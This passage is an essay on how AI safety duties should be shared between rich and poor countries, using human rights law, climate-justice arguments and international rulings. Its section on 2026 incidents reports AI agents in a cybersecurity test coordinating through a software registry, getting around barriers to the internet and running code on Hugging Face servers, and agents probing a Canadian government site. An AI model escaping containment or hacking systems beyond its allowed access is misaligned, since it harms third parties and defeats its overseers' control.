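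Cost affects how much a state must do. A 2018 general comment on the right to life requires a state to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats from private parties, as long as those measures do not place a disproportionate burden on it. A poor country might meet that standard with fewer inspectors than a rich one, but it would still need some if the threat were serious.

Many of the dangers that frontier tests look for, such as help with biological weapons, threaten life more than housing or schooling, so the civil and political covenant is the closer comparison for a duty to test models. However, as the UN Human Rights Committee interprets it, the covenant protects people in a state's territory or under its power or effective control, whatever their nationality. A refugee in Kenya is therefore covered, but it is much less clear whether Kenya owes anything under the covenant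 to a patient abroad whose hospital shuts down after an attack with a Kenyan company's model.

### The clause about non-nationals

Article 2(3) is the only clause in the economic and social covenant that sets a separate rule for developing countries as a class. It lets them decide, "with due regard to human rights and their national economy", how far to guarantee the covenant's economic rights to non-nationals.

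The clause came out of decolonisation. A group of legal experts who met in Maastricht in 1986 concluded that it was meant to end the economic dominance that certain groups of non-nationals had held since colonial times, and that states should read it narrowly. A newly independent country could, for example, reserve some jobs for its citizens. The clause covers only economic rights, so a government can't use it to close primary schools to foreign children.

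Article 2(3) of the economic and social covenant is poor evidence that poor countries owe foreigners less in the case of AI, though a government might cite it that way. The clause allows a developing country to withhold certain economic benefits from foreigners, such as access to jobs. It does not permit the country to expose them to injury, and the civil and political covenant, which protects their lives, has no equivalent clause.

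### The right to development

Governments that want more freedom under AI rules may also appeal to the right to development. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) describes this as an inalienable right of "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. In the vote, 146 states were in favour, the United States was against, and eight states abstained, including Britain, Japan and West Germany (Subedi, *Declaration on the Right to Development*). The declaration isn't binding, and states still disagree about what it requires. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a binding treaty, had recognised the right in 1981.

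The right to development belongs to individuals and peoples, so a government that invokes it is claiming to act for them. The UN Declaration on the Right to Development gives each state the right to make national development policy and the duty to ensure that this policy improves everyone's well-being, lets people take part freely and distributes the benefits fairly. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied the right strictly in 2009, in a case about Kenya's displacement of the Endorois community from its ancestral land. It held that a failure in either the process of development or its results violates the right. A forecast of growth from a national AI industry would not satisfy that test if the people affected had no say.

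States also owe duties to one another, mainly to cooperate and to remove obstacles to development. Subedi cites a UN task force that extended states' responsibility to national policies affecting people outside their jurisdiction. Pakistan could use that idea against an American restriction on chip sales. Nepal could also use it against an Indian policy of allowing untested AI models onto the market, if one of those models disabled Nepali banks.

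The declaration offers little support for delaying safety. It requires equal attention to all rights, and under its preamble, promoting some rights cannot justify denying others.

Akram (2023), who chaired the working group responsible for the *Draft international covenant on the right to development*, submitted it to the UN Human Rights Council. The draft uses a distinction common in human rights law, between duties to respect, protect and fulfil. For example, a state *respects* the right to food by not taking away people's access to food, *protects* it by stopping companies from doing so, and *fulfils* it by helping people get food or providing it.

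In Akram's draft, only the duty to fulfil is progressive, meaning that states may meet it over time as resources allow. The duties to respect and protect would apply from the start, and states would have to take reasonable measures to control companies whose conduct harms people in other countries. The draft accepts common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and special treatment for developing countries, but through "mutually agreed" instruments, so a country could not grant itself relief. Although the draft was written largely to meet developing countries' demands, it would give them no general right to delay controlling their own companies.

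It would also not guarantee them money. In *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, Mussi (2026) finds no explicit duty in the draft to transfer resources, and regards many of its provisions on cooperation as closer to policy guidelines than to binding obligations. She considers the draft's future uncertain.

### How people apply it to AI

Speakers raised fair access to AI in an October 2025 debate on the right to development, according to UN Geneva (2025). The UN Human Rights Council then put a study of AI, cultural rights and the right to development on its agenda for 14 September 2026.

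The South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) proposes a legally binding global baseline for accountability and rights, supplemented by flexible national rules. It recommends that governments strictly regulate AI in sensitive areas such as criminal justice and welfare, and prohibit systems that can't be guaranteed to comply with human rights law. It acknowledges that poorer countries generally lack the capacity to deal with harm from algorithms, and concludes that they need technology and training. The South Centre's *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2026) warns that public authority can shift to foreign vendors when ministries depend on their software. Its remedies include public registers of algorithms, vendor liability, and contracts that require systems to be auditable. A government could adopt most of these remedies by writing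 rules, even if it could not yet afford a laboratory.

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) also supports differentiated duties. It connects progressive realisation with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), citing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and treats both as examples of international law adjusting to what each country can do. But the two principles justify different things. Progressive realisation mainly governs what a state provides to people at home, so it can't by itself justify making people in other countries wait for protection.

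### Sorting five AI safety duties

The distinction between controlling companies and providing services suggests a way to sort AI safety duties. *Duties of restraint* mainly require someone to refrain from an action or follow a legal rule, while *resource duties* mainly require money and skill. Suppose a treaty contained the five duties below, and a lower-middle-income country had one company about to publish an open-weight model.

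| Duty | What the government mainly needs | First sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the release of a model that has failed or skipped a required test | A law, and an official who can order a halt | Restraint |
| Report a serious incident to other governments | A contact point, and a rule that companies must tell it | Restraint |
| Let outside evaluators examine the model | A law giving them access | Restraint |
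| Run a testing institute | Scarce engineers, computing power and millions of dollars a year | Resources |
| Inspect data centres | Trained inspectors and technical equipment | Resources |

On the human rights model, the first three duties would apply at once and the last two would grow with the country's means. But enforcing restraint also costs money. A ban has little effect if no official knows that the company exists, or if a court takes four years to hear the case.

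With taxes at 15 percent of output, Malawi's small reporting office would take about 0.06 percent of government revenue, and an institute with the budget of Britain's would take about 5.5 percent. Malawi could plausibly plead a lack of resources for the institute, but much less plausibly for the office.

Enforcement is also easier when there are few companies to watch. Training a model just past the EU's threshold costs roughly $14 million in rented chips, and a regulator in a poorer country could probably name every local firm able to spend that. The law could ban companies from releasing such a model without a certificate from a recognised evaluator. The company would pay for the test, and the regulator would only have to check the certificate.

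A halt also costs the country any income the model would have brought in. Counting this as a lack of resources would be odd, since nobody thinks a ban on dumping chemicals in a river is unaffordable just because dumping is profitable.

The sorting works less well against people who hide what they are doing. Someone could download an existing model, remove its safeguards with a little further training on a few rented chips, and republish it under a false name. The $14 million hurdle doesn't help in that case, and tracing the person takes skilled investigators. Incident reporting has the same difficulty. A ministry can email what it knows, but it may lack the staff to notice that an AI agent has entered its network.

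Even duties that depend on resources have inexpensive parts. A parliament can give inspectors the right to enter data centres years before the government trains its own inspectors, and foreign inspectors could use that right in the meantime. A country without an AI safety institute can decide whose test results it will accept.

It therefore makes more sense to decide which tasks within each duty can wait than to decide which whole duties can, much as the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights separates the immediate parts of a right from the gradual ones. From the first day, the country in the example could ban untested releases, stop the company it knows about and report the incidents it discovers. It could reasonably ask for more time, or outside help, to find the developers and incidents that nobody has told it about.

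## Fair shares: contribution, capacity and need

Poorer countries also have an argument that depends on neither culture nor growth, about how states should divide a common burden. It is separate from progressive realisation, which concerns what a state owes people at home. A government can accept that testing AI is sensible and affordable and still call the duty unfair, because companies elsewhere built the most powerful systems and earn most of the money from them. This is the moral argument behind common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which the G77 and several civil society networks want to bring into AI governance. Diplomats and philosophers developed the argument mainly for climate change.

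### Principle 7 and its grounds

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) first appeared in Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. The principle bases these responsibilities on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation." In it, developed countries acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

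Principle 7 therefore combines two grounds for asking more of rich countries: *contribution*, the idea that those who caused a problem should fix it, and *capacity*, the idea that those who can pay should pay. The UN climate convention of the same year adds something close to a third ground, *need*, by requiring full consideration of developing countries' specific needs. As a moral principle, need means that nobody should have to give up basic necessities for a common effort while others have plenty.

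Rich states have found capacity easier to accept than contribution, since a state that pays because it is rich admits no fault. Rajamani (2026) explains in *Untangling the Gordian knot* that the climate convention's version of CBDR refers to "respective capabilities" and doesn't mention contributions. States argued over whether past emissions should count until the International Court of Justice said in 2025 that they should. The point mattered so much because developed countries produced 57 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries (LDCs) produced 0.4 percent.

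### Shue and Caney on who should pay

Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) defends a version of all three grounds. On contribution, he compares polluters to children who must clean up their own mess. He argues that a country that grew rich by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens, at least until it has made up for the unfair advantage. Early factory owners couldn't have known about global warming, but Shue thinks their ignorance only rules out punishing them and doesn't cancel the responsibility to repair the damage.

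He illustrates capacity with three people who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third, they keep $6,000, $2,000 and $600, so the equal rate leaves only the poorest person without enough to live on.

Need sets a minimum that people should not be asked to give up. Shue had already distinguished *subsistence emissions*, such as those from burning charcoal to cook dinner, which people produce in meeting vital needs, from *luxury emissions*, such as those from flying to a beach, which they could give up without hardship. He thought it unfair, in a line quoted in *Having Too Much*, "to ask some people to surrender necessities so that other people can retain luxuries". He concludes that, on all three grounds, rich industrial states should bear the initial costs of dealing with climate change, whoever does the work.

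The political theorist Simon Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, reaches a similar conclusion but gives less weight to contribution, because many of the people who caused the emissions are dead, others had a good excuse for not knowing the effects, and some who should pay will refuse. Shue replies that living Europeans still benefit from their ancestors' factories. Caney answers that without industrialisation different people would have been born, so nobody alive today is better off than they would otherwise have been.

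Treating Britain as one continuous polluter avoids that puzzle, but it makes people bear the burden of decisions they had no part in. Caney compares this to giving a child a worse education because a distant ancestor went to Eton.

Caney's alternative combines contribution with capacity. Anyone who exceeds a fair quota of emissions, or has done so since 1990, when ignorance stopped being an excuse, must compensate others. The most advantaged, by which Caney means wealthy people anywhere rather than wealthy countries, must deal with the emissions of the dead, the ignorant and those who won't comply. They must also build institutions that discourage cheating.

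### Who created the risk from AI

Frontier development is even more concentrated than past emissions. The United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models released in 2025, or 88 percent. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing capacity in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China had 15 percent.

Counting notable models is a crude way to measure danger, because a modest research model can count as much as one that can hack a bank. But the best-known incidents of 2026, at Hugging Face and in Australia's health statistics, also involved agents from an American company.

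Caney's main objections to making polluters pay have much less force for AI. The companies that built today's frontier models still exist, and most of the people who made the decisions are alive. They also can't plead ignorance, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Those responsible are also easier to identify. Millions of drivers and factories emit carbon dioxide, but so few companies train frontier models that a treaty could charge them directly, without charging people such as an American nurse who has never used a chatbot.

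Poorer countries have played some part in this history. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, list several ways in which countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence the path to dangerous AI. They could host the data centres that train it or supply workers who rate models' answers during training, and their developers could modify open-weight models. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by the time the paper was written. But taking part in an industry is different from being to blame for it. A worker in Nairobi who rates answers for a few dollars an hour, for example, has no say in whether the company releases the model.

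Past contribution to AI risk is a good reason to charge American and Chinese companies for a common testing fund, whether or not China calls itself a developing country at the WTO. But it does not justify excusing a newcomer from testing. An Indian company about to release its first frontier model has a clean record, and its model could still be as dangerous as an American one.

### Who can manage it

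Managing AI risk takes money, skill and legal authority, and countries have these in different proportions. Money is the easiest to share. The UN already divides its regular budget largely by ability to pay, and caps each member's share at 22 percent and each LDC's at 0.01 percent. If states used the same scale to fund $200 million of AI testing a year, the United States would pay $44 million and China, at about 20 percent, would pay about $40 million. No LDC would pay more than $20,000, so excusing all 44 would cost the fund at most $880,000 a year, less than half a percent of its budget.

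Skill is scarcer, and a country's skill has little to do with how much it contributed to the risk. Britain has a well-funded testing institute, so on the capacity ground it should help test other countries' models even though it did little to create the risk. The United Arab Emirates also has the money to help, although it describes itself as a developing country at the WTO. Shue could treat rich countries and major polluters as roughly the same group, but rich countries and the main contributors to AI risk overlap much less.

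Countries can't share legal authority the way they share costs. If a company in Nairobi is about to publish a dangerous model, donors can pay for the evaluation and send the evaluators, but only Kenya can order the company to stop. A fair division of costs would therefore leave every country with something to do, even if that costs little more than passing a law and naming an official.

Caney's focus on wealthy people also matters for companies. The World Bank estimates that about 75 million Indians lived in extreme poverty in 2022–23. They have a strong claim to be spared the costs of AI safety, but they don't own the companies that can spend $14 million on training a model. Those companies aren't poor, even if many people in their country are, and an exemption based on national income would give the relief to the companies.

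### Which uses of AI resemble subsistence

Some uses of AI in poorer countries do serve urgent needs:

- In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software that reads chest X-rays as a way to screen people for tuberculosis, which helps where radiologists are scarce.
- In 2025 India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers, who need to know when to plant.
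- Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried an assistant built on an OpenAI model in nearly 40,000 patient visits. According to its 2025 study with OpenAI, clinicians who had the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, though patients did not clearly recover better.

*Subsistence Emissions and Climate Justice* (Duus-Otterström, 2023) counts an emission as a subsistence emission only if it serves an urgent purpose and the person has no reasonable way to meet the need with fewer emissions. For AI, the equivalent of the second condition would be that people can't reasonably meet the need with a safer system.

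None of the three examples meets it. X-ray software and weather models are specialised tools that a rule about frontier models needn't cover. The Nairobi clinics did use a powerful general model, but it already existed and its American developer was in a position to test it, so the clinics would have gained nothing from an untested competing model.

Shue's later work suggests a closer parallel. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), he recalls that he first drew his distinction in 1992 to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels, because emissions trading might have priced them out of energy altogether. Clean energy has since become cheap enough to be an alternative for them. The equivalent in AI is a tested model, which already exists for many purposes.

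Poor people's need thus mainly gives them a claim to *access*. A clinic needs a model it can afford, and ideally one it can run on its own computers without depending on a foreign company. Open-weight models are useful for this reason. A safety treaty that stopped their release altogether could hurt people with urgent needs, so a fair treaty would have to provide a substitute. A country cut off from foreign models by sanctions would also have a good argument for building its own, though its patients would still be better off if somebody tested the model first.

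### Where the climate comparison fails

CBDR applies directly to the greenhouse gases that AI produces, and Ray's *Common but Different Futures* (2022) proposes reviving it for that purpose. It applies less directly to AI safety. Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) separates four questions of justice about climate change: who should pay to prevent it, who should pay to cope with it, how wealth must be distributed for bargaining to be fair, and how to allocate the emissions themselves. The first three are easy to apply to AI safety. Someone has to pay for testing and for repairing a hospital's computers after an attack, and Malawi negotiates with the United States from a weak position on both climate and AI. Allocating emissions, however, has no sensible counterpart in AI safety.

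A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so states can treat the atmosphere's remaining capacity as a budget. Shue (1994) argues in *After You* that if the global total must not rise, and the poor must emit more to escape poverty, then the rich must emit less by at least the same amount. Some philosophers would go further and give every person an equal share of the budget. Equal shares make no sense for AI danger. Nobody would propose allowing India 18 of every 100 dangerous releases because it has about 18 percent of the world's people.

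Under the budget, exempting small emitters also adds little to total emissions. If a country produces 1 percent of emissions and an exemption lets it double them, the total rises by 1 percent. But suppose that developers release 100 frontier models in a year, and that the chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 for a tested model and 1 in 100 for an untested one. (Nobody knows the real figures.) If developers test all 100, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 percent. Exempting a single model from testing doubles that to about 2 percent.

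Abungu and colleagues open by quoting Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 claim that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". This is true for a model that can do great damage once anyone can download it, because good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for one failure. As a general claim, it is too strong. A badly governed country with no developers and few chips adds little danger of this kind until someone brings them in. Ordinary AI harms such as spam and petty fraud also add up much as emissions do, so good governance in one country still reduces the total.

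The country responsible also cannot easily make amends afterwards. Duus-Otterström argues that people who are morally permitted to produce subsistence emissions may still have to correct for them, for instance by paying for adaptation, if they can do so without sacrificing vital interests. McLaughlin instead defends an outright exemption for such emissions, combined with payment by those most able to afford it.

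The philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker caught in a blizzard makes Duus-Otterström's position attractive. The hiker may break into a locked cabin to survive but should later pay for the broken window. Paying later works only if the damage can be repaired. A government that allowed the release of an untested model couldn't recall the copies, and no lower-middle-income country could compensate the world for a pandemic.

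AI also differs from climate change in timing. Much of the carbon dioxide warming the planet today entered the atmosphere decades ago, so there is a large past wrong for which to divide responsibility. The worst harms from AI lie mainly ahead, and the countries that cause them may not be the ones that led in 2025. A rule that eased duties for countries with a small past contribution would favour newcomers, which is where any new danger from outside the United States and China would come from.

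An exemption from AI safety duties would also benefit the wrong countries. Every country burns fuel, so an exemption from emissions limits helps even the poorest. A diesel generator, for example, can keep a clinic's lights on. But Malawi trains no frontier models and would gain almost nothing from permission to train one unsafely. Companies in India or the Emirates could gain a good deal from the same permission, though their countries have a weaker claim on grounds of need.

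Malawi, like low-lying islands in the climate talks, is exposed to harm that others cause. States disagree over whether such vulnerability is a separate ground of CBDR, but Rajamani links it to capacity, because poor and badly governed countries are less able to cope. If this is also true of AI, and a hospital in Malawi would recover from a cyberattack more slowly than one in Berlin, vulnerability is a reason for stricter testing of models that others develop.

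### Paying for compliance

Shue concludes that people who lack necessities will still have to cooperate if there is to be any cooperation, but that they shouldn't bear even the costs of their own part in it. For AI, this suggests that fairness requires assisted compliance: Malawi would open its reporting office and someone else would pay the $1 million a year. The smallpox campaign worked partly in this way. A single country with the virus could have reinfected all the others, so rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones eliminate it. By the World Health Organization's official account, international donors provided about $98 million and the affected countries about $200 million. The help was far from complete, but the world has had no natural case of smallpox since 1977.

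Governments in poorer countries have good reason to doubt that the money will come. In 2009 rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. By the OECD's count, the total was $83 billion in 2020 and didn't reach the target until 2022. The UN's target for aid, 0.7 percent of national income, dates from 1970, and few donors have ever met it.

States sometimes don't even agree on who has promised to pay. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Reassessing Common But Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* (2024), states set up a fund for climate damage without specifying who should pay into it. When they negotiated a new climate finance goal, the EU wanted large polluters outside the traditional group of rich countries to contribute, while China and Saudi Arabia insisted that only developed countries should pay. An AI testing fund would probably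 face the same dispute, and China and the United Arab Emirates could again present themselves as developing countries.

Shue imagines a starving man whose neighbour wants him to stop looking for food and help mend a leaking roof, without promising him anything to eat. The man is entitled to refuse. Malawi could likewise refuse to divert nurses' salaries to an AI office in return for a pledge of funding, and it would be fair to delay its duty to set up the office until the money arrived.

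But stopping a company from publishing an untested model is more like asking someone not to light a fire against a neighbour's wall. Shue's argument relies on a duty not to harm others, which people owe even to strangers abroad. The company can also pay for its own test, even if donors break their promises.

Caney thinks that people who have done their share, and must now do more because others have defaulted, have a just complaint against the defaulters but shouldn't respond by disregarding those who would otherwise suffer. He was writing about the well-off, and a poor government has a better excuse for doing less. If donors don't provide the money they promised, the government can be excused for not setting up an office it can't afford or employing inspectors it can't train. It still can't be excused for letting a company put patients in Manila or Nairobi at risk, because those patients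 didn't break the promise.

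## Harm to people in other countries: ethics and law

The main objection to applying the sequencing of rights to AI is that the delay may harm people in other countries. A government that postpones press freedom until the country is richer makes its own people wait, but one that postpones the testing of frontier models also puts foreigners at risk. Those foreigners neither agreed to the delay nor share in the growth it is supposed to bring.

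A worker in Shanghai who had few political rights in 1991 at least saw wages rise over the next three decades. But if an untested AI model from Bengaluru shut down a hospital in Manila, the patients there would receive none of the company's export revenue.

### Testing the objection

Citizens often haven't agreed to wait either. Tanzania's government forced two million people into new villages without asking them, and Ghana's government jailed a man for wanting a debate. If it is wrong to impose a risk on people who haven't accepted it, many governments that put development first were already wronging their own citizens. This makes domestic delay look worse, but it doesn't make endangering foreigners any more acceptable.

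Foreigners are also in a worse position than citizens in some respects. Even under a dictatorship, a citizen may use the roads and clinics that growth pays for, and her government can compensate her later if it chooses. A patient in Manila has little influence over an Indian regulator except through the Philippine government.

A government could agree to a risk on behalf of its people. If the Philippines signs a treaty that gives India five extra years to comply, it has accepted some risk, perhaps because it thinks India would otherwise stay out. The objection that people in other countries have not consented is therefore stronger against a country that exempts itself than against a deferral that other states have negotiated. But some governments represent their people poorly, and states outside the treaty have not agreed to the deferral.

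Consent can't be the only test of whether a state wrongs foreigners by putting them at risk, because states constantly expose foreigners to small risks without asking them, for instance by letting aircraft fly over their cities. In a 1972 article on accident law, the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested a better test, which is whether people expose one another to roughly the same danger. Drivers do, so nobody wrongs anyone merely by driving. Someone who uses explosives next to a neighbour's house creates a danger that the neighbour doesn't create in return. By this test, Malawi has a complaint against every country that releases frontier models, since it releases none itself. If India were exempt from testing and America were not, Americans would have a complaint against India too.

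Some foreigners do share the gains, since a clinic in Malawi can download an open-weight model from Bengaluru for free, but the clinic's gain doesn't compensate the patients in Manila.

An Indian minister might answer that most of the danger comes from the United States and China, which dominate frontier development. The United States also rejects any global regulator, so the minister could fairly ask why India should accept a duty that the largest producer of the risk refuses. This is a good argument for binding the United States and China at least as strictly as India, and it might justify India in refusing to sign until they do. But it gives India little justification for releasing an untested model in the meantime, because many of the people at risk would live in countries such as Nepal and Bangladesh, which have no more control over American policy than India does.

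Harm to foreigners also distorts a government's judgement. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a country $100 million and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, spread evenly over the world's people. The expected damage is $1 billion. India, with about 18 percent of the world's people, would expect to bear $180 million of it and would have a selfish reason to hold back. The United Arab Emirates would expect to bear about $1.3 million and the United States about $40 million, so both would expect to gain from the release. Under these assumptions, the temptation to release the model depends on a country's share of the world's population, not its income. This is a reason for common rules, and it applies to rich countries as much as to poor ones.

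### Incidents that crossed borders in 2026

The best-documented cases of 2026 began, or appear to have begun, with American companies. In one, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian health database. In another, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the government website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Canada's government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

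Transluce warned the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. Canada is a rich country with a capable cybersecurity agency. A poorer government might wait longer for such a warning or never receive one.

The July attack on Hugging Face, which has offices in New York and Paris, did more damage. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test used an internal software registry as a message board, coordinated with one another and got around the barriers between them and the internet. They then ran code on 41 of the live "workers" that serve Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

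Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing.

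These cases confirm that AI risk spreads from the United States to other countries, but the victims that can be named are mostly in other rich countries or in the United States itself. Most of the harm may still fall on poor countries, since poorer governments are less likely to notice an intrusion, but there is little evidence of this so far. The damage was also modest compared with the disasters that safety rules are meant to prevent.

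Several of the incidents happened during testing, which complicates the case for making every country run its own tests. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, Irregular, a specialist testing firm, made the mistake, and the model then changed another company's internal systems. If experts make such mistakes, a new and underfunded institute could make them too. A treaty that gave poorer countries a lighter standard for containing models during tests might therefore cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Sending the model to an experienced foreign laboratory would often be safer and cheaper.

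### The duty to prevent harm

The EU can investigate because American companies want European customers. Malawi has no such leverage and would have to rely on general international law, under which states have a duty, often called the no-harm rule, to prevent serious harm to other states.

In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. In a leading 1949 judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. Albania was among the poorest countries in Europe, but a warning would have cost it almost nothing.

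The duty requires *due diligence*, which means taking the care that can reasonably be expected of a state, not guaranteeing that no harm will occur. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the ICJ explained that a state must adopt suitable rules and show some vigilance in enforcing them, including against private companies.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in 19 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to "take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm", or at least to minimise the risk. Other articles require the state to authorise such activities in advance, base its decision on an assessment of the risk, and notify states that might be harmed. The articles cover risks with a high chance of significant harm as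 well as those with a low chance of disastrous harm. Many of the dangers that frontier AI tests are meant to detect are of the second kind.

The articles give development a limited role. Under Article 10, states negotiating over preventive measures are to weigh an activity's social and economic benefits to the host country against the potential harm to others. India could therefore cite jobs and export revenue in talks with Nepal about what tests to require. The Commission wrote in its commentary that a state's economic level affects how much care others can expect of it, but can't release it from the duty. The Commission expects at least some vigilance and monitoring from any government.

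The General Assembly has commended the articles to governments, but states have never turned them into a treaty. They are influential mainly because international courts cite them when working out what general law requires.

### Nauru and the seabed

Deep-sea mining closely parallels the case of a poor country with one ambitious technology company. Under the law of the sea, a company that wants to explore the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it, and the sponsor must ensure that the company follows the rules. In 2008 the Pacific island of Nauru, which had about 10,000 people, sponsored a company called Nauru Ocean Resources. Nauru then began to worry about what it would have to pay if something went wrong.

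In 2010, Nauru asked the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the international seabed, to seek legal advice. Like many developing countries, Nauru lacked the money and technology to mine and had to work with foreign investors. It argued that a country sponsoring mining at sea could "face losing more than it actually has", whereas a country that mines on land usually risks only what it already has. If the potential liability was too great, Nauru said, poor countries would be unable to take part in an industry that the law of the sea was meant to open to them.

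The Authority replaced Nauru's questions with three broader ones and sent them to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In their answer, *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the judges concluded that the general rules on sponsors' responsibilities and liability "apply equally to all sponsoring States, whether developing or developed".

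The judges based this conclusion on the wording of the treaty. The Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for attention to developing countries' needs, but only "as specifically provided for" in its rules on the deep seabed. Those rules reserve mining areas for the Authority and developing countries, and require training and technology transfer, but they do not specifically provide for lighter responsibilities. An AI treaty could similarly give poorer countries preferential access to models and computing power while holding their companies to the same safety rules. A government that wants relief from a particular safety duty should get it written into the treaty, because judges may not infer it from general language about development.

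The judges added that equal treatment would discourage companies in rich states from setting up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict controls. They feared the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", like the flags of convenience under which many ships sail. The concern was realistic, since a Canadian mining company later came to own Nauru Ocean Resources. AI companies might also relocate to escape strict controls.

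The opinion still allowed the precautionary requirement to be stricter for developed states. This was because mining regulations required sponsors to follow the precautionary principle as stated in the Rio Declaration, under which states apply it "according to their capabilities". The judges didn't extend this flexibility to a separate duty to follow the best environmental practices, because the text of that duty didn't mention capabilities.

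They also thought the labels "developed" and "developing" were too crude. The standard in a given case depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the state in the relevant field. For AI, this would set a higher standard for the Emirates or India than for Malawi, whatever each country calls itself at the WTO. Expertise that a foreign institute offers for free might also count, since it is arguably "available" too.

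Nauru got some reassurance about its potential liability. A state that sponsors a company is liable for damage only if the state failed to carry out its own responsibilities and that failure caused the damage. The claimant must prove that causal link. The state is not liable for the company's breaches if it has adopted laws and administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for making the company comply. A contract with the company can't replace those laws.

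This is a good approach for a government that fears it could never pay for the damage from a dangerous AI model. It could limit its liability by passing and enforcing a decent law, without needing an exemption. But if the government has done this and the company is bankrupt, the victims may get nothing.

### The 2025 climate opinion

The ICJ discussed differences between countries at more length in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. Ninety-nine states and 13 international organisations made submissions. Advisory opinions don't bind states the way judgments do, but governments and courts treat them as strong evidence of what the law is.

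The judges describe common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as a guide to interpreting environmental treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding. The principle "does not establish new obligations". A court would first find that a duty exists, then use CBDR to decide how much that duty requires of a particular country.

The judges called a state's capabilities "a key factor" in due diligence. They quoted the 2001 commentary, which expects more care from a state with a well-developed economy and advanced systems of government than from one less well placed. A state may not be in breach for failing to prevent harm if it can't obtain scientific information or act on it properly, for instance because it lacks resources. By the same reasoning, Malawi would hardly be at fault for missing a hidden flaw in a model if only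 a few laboratories could have found it.

But the opinion limits how far a government can rely on its lack of means. States must actively seek the information they need to judge a risk, and the Court expects them to use suitable technology where it is readily available. A ministry couldn't ignore a foreign institute's published warning about a local company's model and then plead ignorance. The Court also wrote that limited capability "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption" from due diligence. A lighter standard fits that wording well, and a short deferral while a government hires staff might too. An exemption for every country below a certain income would be much harder to reconcile with it.

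The care a country must take also increases as its economy and capacity grow. Some states had argued for fixed groups. According to *Dynamic differentiation and common but differentiated responsibilities under the Paris Agreement*, in the *Cambridge International Law Journal*, Argentina told the Court that it must respect the categories states had agreed in the 1992 climate convention. The judges instead read the Paris Agreement to mean that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static" and depends on its current circumstances. They described a spectrum, with the most developed countries at one end, the least developed at the other, and countries that have progressed considerably since 1992 in between.

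For AI, this would mean that countries graduate gradually, with no fixed date. India's duties would increase as its testing skills improved, and its government would not have to declare that the country was no longer poor. But nobody could say exactly what India was required to do in a given year. Verfassungsblog's *Cooperation Without Justice?* (2025) makes the same criticism of the climate opinion, which establishes that developed countries must do more but doesn't specify how much more.

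Two judges, Dalveer Bhandari of India and Sarah Cleveland of the United States, added a joint declaration. Rajamani quotes their warning that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card". Hailes (2026) reports in *Fossil fuel abolition in international law and arbitration* that they also thought states with greater resources must move away from fossil fuels faster and give poorer states money and technology. A declaration carries less weight than the main opinion, as the University of Sussex's *What does the International Court of Justice ruling mean* explains, so the full Court's rejection of a general exemption is the stronger authority.

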